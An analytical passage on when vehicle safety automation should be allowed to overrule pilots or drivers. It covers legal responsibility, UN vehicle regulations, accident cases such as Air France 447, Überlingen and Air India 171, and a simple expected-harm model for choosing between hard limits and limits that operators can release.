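Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. Reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, after investigators had already faulted the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mainly after a sudden, highly publicised accident.

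Elish's main aviation example is Air France 447, which is a good test because a court has since examined it at length. American news reports in 2012 did concentrate on the pilots' confusion, and one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew of the icing problem with the speed sensors. But Elish understates how much control the pilots had. She describes the autopilot as overruling pilots in normal law, but the envelope protections do this, and on this flight the aircraft had lost its stall protection. No limit stopped the crew from lowering the nose, but they did not understand the aircraft's condition.

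AFP reports that in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal, contrary to the early headlines, held Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible", and that the presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". The court found that the companies had failed to prepare the pilots, though it did not rule out pilot error. *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the French airline pilots' union welcomed the decision. Bir (2026) notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that even the 2023 acquittal covered only the criminal charges and left the companies with civil liability.

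Elish's idea describes the first public reaction to the crash well, but it fits the outcome in court poorly unless the companies' appeal succeeds. The delay still matters, because for most of 17 years the pilots' families had no judgment that cleared the pilots.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018, fits the idea better. Uber's software failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the company had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But she alone faced a criminal charge, even though Uber had chosen to remove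 a safety limit and rely on one person to watch a machine that seldom needed help.

### The pilot's final authority in American law

The rule that pilots cite most often is the US federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3, which makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the other rules in Part 91 as far as necessary, and must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

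Section 91.3 governs how people operate aircraft. It permits a pilot to leave an assigned altitude in an emergency, but does not require a manufacturer to build an aircraft that can pull 3 g. Separate rules cover design. Since the A320, the FAA has approved hard limits under these rules through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features the ordinary rules did not foresee. For later Airbuses, the conditions require the protections to take effect smoothly and to leave the pilot enough freedom to manoeuvre safely, including at least 2.5 g with the flaps up.

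Another design rule, section 25.1302, requires equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". The rule helps pilots who were never told about a function such as MCAS more than pilots who want to exceed a known limit, because a regulator can decide that no task requires a stall. Neogi and colleagues add that such rules assume a traditional arrangement, in which the aircraft is a tool and the pilot is responsible for using it safely.

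Elish reports that American courts have consistently relied on the pilot's final authority when assigning liability. Her source is a 1983 legal study, which predates the first airliner with full envelope protection by five years, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a pilot whose correct command the computers had blocked.

### Drivers and the Vienna Convention

In most of Europe and many other countries, the law on drivers' control of their vehicles starts from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, to which the United States is not a party. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Article 13 requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can carry out any required manoeuvre. On a strict reading, a brake that the driver cannot release might violate both articles.

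An amendment that took effect in March 2016 dealt with this problem by adding paragraph 5bis to Article 8. The paragraph allows a system that influences how a vehicle is driven if the system complies with the international technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore does not require an override in a system that meets the technical rules, although people often summarise the amendment as a right to override.

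Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, goes further by treating the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use. The system must comply with technical rules and the country's own law on how it may operate, and the provision applies only within that country's territory. Responsibility can then move from the driver to the company behind the system, as it does under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company has to answer to the regulator.

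In practice, technical rules determine how much control the driver keeps. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, lets a lane-keeping system turn the wheel, but the driver must be able to overcome it with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to lift 5 kilograms. Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, lets drivers interrupt the braking. If the car also has an off switch, the system must come back on the next time the driver starts the car.

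### Where the law allows no release

Other rules provide no override. Regulation No. 13-H, on car brakes, forbids a manual switch for disabling the anti-lock system. Few drivers would want one, because a car can't be steered with its wheels locked and seldom stops sooner that way, except on loose gravel or deep snow.

European law requires speed limiters that hold lorries above 3.5 tonnes to 90 km/h, and UN Regulation No. 89 does not let the driver raise or remove the set speed, even temporarily. This makes overtaking slow. A lorry at 90 km/h that has to gain 50 metres on one at 88 km/h needs 90 seconds and more than 2 kilometres of road. Legislators evidently think the restriction is worthwhile for such heavy vehicles, but they exempt emergency services, whose drivers are the most likely to need the extra speed.

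Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane, contains the most direct permission to overrule a driver. The driver can normally take over by steering, braking or accelerating, but the system may weaken or suppress any input that it detects is creating an imminent risk of collision. This could protect a driver who wakes suddenly and jerks the wheel towards a lorry. The rule applies only when the car was already driving itself, so it gives little guidance on how far a machine may overrule someone who has been driving all along.

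American car rules do not depend on the convention, and under the braking rule due in 2029, ordinary drivers will likewise be unable to switch off the braking system at normal speeds.

### Who answers when the machine is wrong

The largest payments so far followed the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about 2.5 billion dollars to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of the money went to airlines, and 500 million dollars to a fund for the victims' families. The charge was that Boeing employees had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked, which kept MCAS out of manuals and training. The charge did not cover the decision to make MCAS rely on one sensor. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, after a further agreement with Boeing.

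Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. A jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers had presented him as a scapegoat for the company, which suggests that a manufacturer's employee can also become a moral crumple zone, even if they did not fly the aircraft that crashed.

In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability for compensation in November 2021, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Investigators had disagreed about the crew's part in the crash, but the families could be compensated without proving that the pilots had acted correctly. In this case responsibility did move from the operator to the designer, which the reply to the pilots' argument depends on.

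Drivers who complain about false braking have found it harder to sue as a group. Owners of several Nissan models brought a class action in which they alleged that their automatic brakes responded to obstacles that were not there. In 2024, a federal appeals court set aside the lower court's decision to let them sue together, partly because Nissan had updated the software and the cars might no longer share one defect. Each owner's loss is usually too small to justify a separate case. Manufacturers may therefore pay less in court for a safety limit that is slightly wrong in many cars than for one that fails disastrously in a few.

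Releasing a safety limit does not necessarily return all responsibility to the operator. In 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida bent down to find his phone while Autopilot was steering. He kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and the car killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault. In August 2025, a jury assigned him 67 per cent of the responsibility and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about 243 million dollars, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Autopilot is a driving aid, not a safety limit, but the case suggests that designers should not treat every press of the accelerator as an informed decision.

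The manufacturer does not always set the limit. Rogers described an airline that had capped the engines of its A319s at 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. He warned that if an aircraft crashed because it lacked the extra thrust, lawyers would have a strong case for negligence against whoever had chosen the lower figure.

In the European Union, a new product liability directive will make some of these claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. Injured people do not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. But manufacturers still have a defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. This defence should rarely cover an automatic brake that responds to a shadow, because no law requires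 that response. It could protect the maker of a lorry's speed limiter if a driver needed a few more kilometres per hour to escape a collision, because the law forbids releasing the limiter.

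## When the limit should prevail

European law prevents lorry drivers from overriding the speed limiter but lets car drivers override speed assistance. Both rules can be right, because the best rule depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### A threshold for each conflict

Suppose a machine is about to block a command that the operator insists on. Let *p* be the chance that the limit is right. *H* is the harm if the operator prevails when the limit was right, and *M* is the harm if the machine prevails when the limit was wrong. On average, letting the operator prevail does harm *pH*, and letting the machine prevail does harm (1 − *p*)*M*. The machine should prevail when (1 − *p*)*M* is smaller than *pH*, which rearranges to

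*p* > *M*/(*H* + *M*).

If the operator's mistake and the machine's mistake would do equal harm, the limit should prevail when the machine is right in more than half of the conflicts. If the operator's mistake would do 99 times as much harm as the machine's, the machine has to be right in more than one conflict in 100. If the machine's mistake would do nine times as much harm as the operator's, it has to be right in more than nine out of ten.

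*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a similar threshold for people who take over from a robot. It too can depend only on the ratio of two costs, and is 0.5 when they are equal. But these are costs of the switch itself, such as the mental effort of taking over, and a vehicle's designer would have to add them to *H* and *M*.

The chance *p* applies only to cases where the machine and the human disagree, so it can be far lower than the machine's overall accuracy. The alcohol sensor, for example, was very accurate overall but wrong in about half of its refusals. Even so, a *p* of one half is more than enough for the limit to prevail if a wrong refusal delays a driver by a few minutes and a drunk trip may kill someone.

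Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, also use probability theory to argue that a machine may sometimes take authority on its own initiative. They note that whether "the human must have final authority over the automation" depends on the context.

The value of *p* also changes during an emergency. Suppose a car predicts 100 times that it will hit a stopped vehicle. In 10 of these cases the driver has not seen the vehicle, and in 90 the driver is about to steer round it. If the car brakes at once, it is right 10 per cent of the time. If it warns the driver and waits a second, perhaps 3 of the 10 inattentive drivers brake and 85 of the 90 attentive ones start to steer. Of the 12 drivers who have still done nothing, 7 need help, so *p* has risen to 58 per cent, but the delay leaves the car less room to stop. The F-16's ground-collision system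 waits until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have acted, which makes *p* very high.

### A hard limit or one with a release

The threshold covers only two outcomes. A release adds a third, in which the limit prevails at first and then gives way to the pilot's or driver's command. The following invented figures show how the choice works.

Suppose that over some period operators make 10 errors that a limit would catch, and the limit makes *f* false interventions. Each error or false intervention causes a fatal accident if nobody corrects it. With no limit, there are 10 accidents. A hard limit prevents those 10 but causes *f* others.

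Now add a release. Operators under stress misuse it in 30 per cent of the genuine cases, which causes 3 accidents. They also use it in time to escape 90 per cent of the false interventions, so 0.1*f* of those remain. The total is 3 + 0.1*f*, and the hard limit does better while

*f* < 3 + 0.1*f*, or *f* < 3.3.

The limit with a release is the best of the three options when there are between 3.3 and 70 false interventions. Above 70, having no limit would be safer.

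More generally, if operators misuse the release in a share *s* of their *g* genuine errors and use it to escape a share *r* of the *f* false interventions, the hard limit is better than the release when *f* is less than *sg*/*r*. In the table, *g* is always 10.

| Release misused in genuine errors | False interventions escaped | Hard limit is best while *f* is | Release is best while *f* is |
|---|---|---|---|
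| 30% | 90% | below 3.3 | 3.3 to 70 |
| 10% | 90% | below 1.1 | 1.1 to 90 |
| 60% | 90% | below 6.7 | 6.7 to 40 |
| 30% | 50% | below 6 | 6 to 14 |
| 60% | 50% | below 10 | never |

In the last row, a release is never the best choice. It can be the best choice only if *r* is larger than *s*, that is, if operators use it in a larger share of the cases where the machine is wrong than of the cases where they are wrong. If they use it at the same rate in both, its use is no evidence of who is right.

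Nobody has measured all four inputs for the same limit. Accident records give some idea of the genuine errors, such as the 27 stalls among 75 airline upsets. They also give a rough lower bound on false interventions. Investigators knew of one case of the Qantas 72 fault in 28 million flight hours, but that rate covers a single fault, and others may not have come to light.

The two shares that describe the release are close to guesswork. The captain of Colgan Air 3407 overpowered a correct stick pusher three times, which shows that misuse happens but not how often. The evidence on escapes comes from three 737 MAX flights. One of the three crews saved its aircraft from MCAS, and it had a third pilot to help. That is far from 90 per cent, but Boeing had prepared the crews badly, and better training should raise the figure.

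This uncertainty slightly favours a release. Suppose a designer thinks *f* is equally likely to be 1 or 10. A hard limit then causes 1 or 10 accidents, an average of 5.5. The release causes 3.1 or 4, an average of about 3.6. The release causes more accidents than the hard limit if the machine turns out to be very reliable, but fewer if the designer was too confident in the machine.

### What moves the numbers

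Whether a release helps depends mostly on whether the operator has time to notice that the machine is wrong, decide to overrule it and reach the switch. Without that time, a release adds only the risk of misuse. The crew of Lufthansa 1829 had minutes to exchange messages with the ground, but a pilot 50 feet above a river has no time for that, so *r* may be close to zero.

A safe fallback, such as staying parked, lowers *M*. An aircraft in flight has no such fallback, so designers should demand better evidence before they let a machine overrule the pilot.

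Independent sensing raises *p*, because a false reading is then less likely to pass every check.

Designers also need a complete list of the good reasons for crossing a limit, since every reason they miss adds to *f*. For some limits the list is short; no airline crew, for example, has a good reason to stall an airliner full of passengers. But the list for a road speed limit has no obvious end, which is one reason to let drivers exceed it.

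The formula adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. A racing driver who switches off stability control on a closed track mostly risks their own life, whereas an airline pilot or lorry driver also endangers people who had no say. This weakens the operator's claim to take a risk by choice. The operator still has a claim to release a limit that is about to kill everyone, because the passengers would want that too.

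### Rail speed protection

On 12 May 2015, an Amtrak train heading north from Philadelphia entered a curve with a 50 mph limit at 106 mph. It derailed, killing eight people. Sideways acceleration in a curve grows with the square of speed, so the train's was about 4.5 times what it would have been at the limit. The NTSB concluded that the driver had lost track of where he was, probably because an emergency on another train had distracted him. It also found that automatic speed enforcement would have prevented the derailment.

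Amtrak's signalling already forced southbound trains to slow down before the curve, because they approached it at up to 110 mph, fast enough to overturn. Northbound trains were supposed to approach at no more than 80 mph, a speed at which they would have stayed on the rails. Amtrak had guarded against a driver who forgot to slow down but not against one who sped up. Within days of the accident, it extended the enforcement to northbound trains.

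Speed protection on railways meets nearly all the conditions for a hard limit. The safe speed for a curve hardly changes from day to day, and when a train stops unnecessarily, signals normally keep other trains away. If a false stop does a thousandth of the harm of a derailment, the machine needs to be right in only about one conflict in 1,000. With the misuse and escape rates used above, a hard limit would be better than a release as long as there were fewer than about 3,300 false stops for every 10 genuine errors.

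The evidence from railways fits this reasoning. By the NTSB's count, automatic train control of the kind now required could have prevented more than 150 American rail accidents since 1969, which killed more than 300 people. In 2003, Britain finished installing a system that brakes trains when they approach certain signals and speed restrictions too fast. Within about a decade, the danger from trains passing red signals was roughly 90 per cent below its 2001 level, according to the industry's risk model. Better driver training and signal layouts contributed to that fall, and a model's estimate is weaker evidence than a count of accidents. But no plausible number of injuries from unneeded braking would cancel a benefit of that size.

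Automatic braking still depends on the wheels gripping the rails. Near Salisbury in October 2021, a train slid past a red signal on rails coated with crushed leaves and hit another train, even though the system had applied the emergency brake.

Stopping is also not always safe. In November 1972, a fire broke out on a Japanese express in the 14-kilometre Hokuriku Tunnel. The crew stopped at once, as a railway rule required, and 30 people died, mostly from smoke. Three years earlier, another crew had broken the same rule in the same tunnel, driven their burning train out and saved everyone. The railway disciplined them and changed the rule only after the 1972 fire. A speed limit would not have prevented either crew from driving out, but an automatic brake triggered by a fire alarm would have. Some trains that use long tunnels therefore let the driver delay a stop when a passenger pulls the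 alarm.

### Überlingen and the order of precedence

A collision-avoidance system called TCAS detects other aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. In most aircraft the pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One air traffic controller was working two positions while maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert and main telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an order to climb, and the freighter's issued an order to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated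 his order and the crew kept descending. The freighter's crew followed their TCAS order and also descended. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller did not know that TCAS had given any instructions. German investigators found that the international and company rules about which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. The same kind of conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001.

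In November 2003, ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, windshear or terrain take priority over TCAS, because climbing away from another aircraft does not help if the plane stalls or hits a hill.

The formula does not fully explain this rule. Here, unlike in most conflicts, whether a command is safe depends on which authority another operator obeys. Even if climbing and descending would work equally well, a controller who picks a direction without knowing what TCAS has ordered has about an even chance of sending one aircraft the same way TCAS is sending the other. A fixed rule removes that risk if both crews follow it, so a pilot who makes an exception on good evidence may still make a collision more likely. Later TCAS software is better at detecting that the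 other aircraft is not following its order, and can then reverse the order it gave its own aircraft.

### Germanwings 9525

Most safety limits are designed for operators who want to survive. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit and locked him out. He set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

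The flight envelope protections did not stop the descent, because the aircraft remained under control and within its speed limits. A terrain warning sounded repeatedly near the end, but a warning cannot stop someone who means to crash. A limit that pulled the aircraft up, as the F-16's does, would have needed the aircraft's position, its path and a map of the mountains, but no information about the co-pilot's intentions.

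Safe Autonomy's *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019) describes designs in which one component drives the vehicle and a simpler, more trustworthy one checks it. It advises designers to assume that the driving component "maliciously attempts to compromise safety" with full knowledge of the design, and to ask whether it could succeed. It also warns against letting the driving component tell the checker to allow an action it has blocked. The advice is about software, but the co-pilot of Flight 9525, who crashed the plane deliberately, was close to the attacker it describes.

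A pilot like this would misuse a release every time, so *s* is 100 per cent and the release is worth nothing. He also had ten minutes to find the switch or cut the system's power. To stop him, the limit would have to be impossible to turn off from the cockpit, which would expose every other flight to its errors. Airlines make roughly 35 million flights a year, so a terrain limit that caused one fatal accident in every 100 million flights would cause one about every three years. Investigators have attributed at least two airliner crashes since 2010 to a pilot's deliberate act, including this one and LAM Mozambique Flight 470 in 2013. Preventing such acts would therefore not by itself justify a limit with that error rate.

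A terrain limit would also prevent accidental flights into mountains, which strengthens the case for it. But a limit that pilots could override would keep most of that benefit, because a crew who do not know the mountain is there will seldom have a reason to resist the automatic pull-up. And any limit must allow aircraft to approach the ground near airports so they can land, and a pilot determined to crash could still do so there.

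### Air India 171 and the fuel switches

On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to the preliminary report, both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart, about three seconds after the aircraft left the ground, and the engines lost power.

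Fear of Landing's *Air India 171 Crash Triggered by Fuel Cutoff* (2025) gives the sequence from that report. The first switch returned to "run" ten seconds after the cutoff and the second a few seconds later. Both engines began to relight and one started to recover, but the recording ended 29 seconds after the cutoff. The cockpit recorder had picked up one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other saying he had not.

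Investigators have not established why the switches moved. The preliminary report drew no conclusions and assigned no blame (Fortune, 2025). It did rule out some other explanations for the crash, including bad weather and contaminated fuel, according to Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026). In July 2026 an Indian minister said that the manufacturer had examined the switches and their locks and found nothing abnormal, though inspection of the wider thrust control module continued (ETV Bharat, *Air-India Flight Crash*, 2026).

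NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government told India's Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the investigation was in its final stage. At the end of that month, a pilots' federation asked the investigators to examine an electrical failure on the same aircraft in 2022, without claiming it caused the crash. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) adds that nobody had set a date for the final report.

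It would be a mistake for an aircraft to block every command to cut off its engines' fuel in flight. According to Avaz's *Objavljen izvještaj*, pilots use the fuel switches to shut down an engine that has failed in the air. If both engines fail, the procedure described in Rediff's *AI 171 Crash Probe* (2025) is to check the switch positions and try to restart the engines. A block that interfered with these steps could turn a recoverable failure into a crash.

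A narrower limit is easier to defend. The computer could block a command to cut off the second engine's fuel if both engines had been producing normal thrust a moment earlier and the aircraft was still close to the ground. A crew could still shut down one burning engine, and restarting two failed engines would not trigger the block. A wrong command would do enormous harm because the crew would have no time to undo it at that height.

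Such a block could itself fail. After a crash landing or an aborted take-off, the crew may have to cut off fuel to both engines at the same time to prevent a fire, so the computer would have to detect that the aircraft was on the ground. The A320 accident at Warsaw shows that a computer can fail to do so. Designers would also have to show that a false engine reading could not stop the crew from cutting off fuel to a burning engine. The cause of the switch movements on Flight 171 is unknown, so nobody can yet say that even a perfect block would have saved the aircraft.

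### Grave risk or a list of vetoes

Designers cannot redo the calculation during each emergency, so they need a policy that settles most conflicts in advance. In *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, Atkins (2009) proposes that the operator keep final authority until the risk becomes "grave". The automation would then overrule the operator just in time, and only to return the vehicle to a safe state. It would have to monitor the vehicle, predict the near-term risk, work out a way to reduce it and warn the operator if time allows.

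This policy resembles the F-16's automatic pull-up, and it benefits because *p* rises the longer the operator fails to act. It also covers combinations of events that nobody thought of, if the computer can recognise the resulting danger. But someone has to decide what counts as grave. The threshold *M*/(*H* + *M*) is one way to decide, although it gives different answers for a train and an aircraft. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, likewise argues that a car must sometimes take authority from the driver automatically to keep the driver safe.

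The other policy is to list the commands that the machine may refuse. *ADR-0011 — T0 Safety Vetoes Over Pilot Input* (2026), a design record from a drone project, gives an example of such a list. The project had previously let a remote pilot command aggressive manoeuvres even when the drone could barely determine its position, and only logged the decision. A review criticised this because stressed pilots over-correct when they see the drone drift, and order it home when it cannot navigate there.

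The new table has seven entries, each pairing a type of command with a condition of the drone. If the drone loses its visual tracking, the computer caps how fast the pilot can make it rotate. If violent movement has overloaded the motion sensors, the computer briefly delays the pilot's aggressive inputs. If the drone cannot perceive its surroundings at all, the computer refuses both aggressive manoeuvres and orders to fly home, and instead makes a controlled descent on the spot. The pilot keeps authority for any combination not in the table. The computer logs every veto. Entries may be added, but nobody may remove one or switch the table off.

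The designers considered reducing the pilot's authority gradually but rejected the idea because they thought a stick that slowly went "mushy" would make pilots over-correct just when the drone was in trouble. The racing drivers in the simulator preferred a gradual reduction, and the record contains no flight data to settle the disagreement. The designers also rejected an "expert mode" that would lift every veto, though they admitted that the system will one day wrongly veto a pilot who knows the aircraft better than the system does.

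According to the table, the drone rejects some orders to fly home when it has only lost visual tracking or expects to cross a geofence. Their defence, that most vetoes are mild and that the drone refuses outright only when it is completely blind, is therefore not quite accurate. The vetoes also depend on the drone assessing its own condition correctly. If a working drone wrongly classified itself as blind, it would descend wherever it happened to be, perhaps onto a road or into a lake.

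The list never blocks the pilot's "kill" command. This makes sense for a drone with nobody on board, since dropping it may be the only way to keep it away from people. The nearest equivalent on an airliner is cutting off the fuel to both engines, and blocking that command is much easier to justify. Designers should therefore not copy a list from one vehicle to another without asking again who would be hurt.

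A list of specific dangers is easier to inspect and test because engineers can check every entry, but it misses any danger that nobody has named. A policy based on grave risk misses fewer dangers but needs a more complicated computer, which can go wrong in more ways. Safe Autonomy describes the same trade-off in software, where a simple checker blocks some safe actions and a more permissive one is harder to verify.

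The better policy also depends on whether the computer could still prevent a crash at the last moment. In a dive towards a mountain, the danger builds as the aircraft descends, and the computer can wait until a pull-up is nearly the last option. If a pilot cuts off fuel to both engines at low altitude, no later manoeuvre is available, so a limit can help only by refusing the command. A vehicle can use both policies, refusing a short list of commands whose effects nobody could reverse in time and taking over late when danger builds up.
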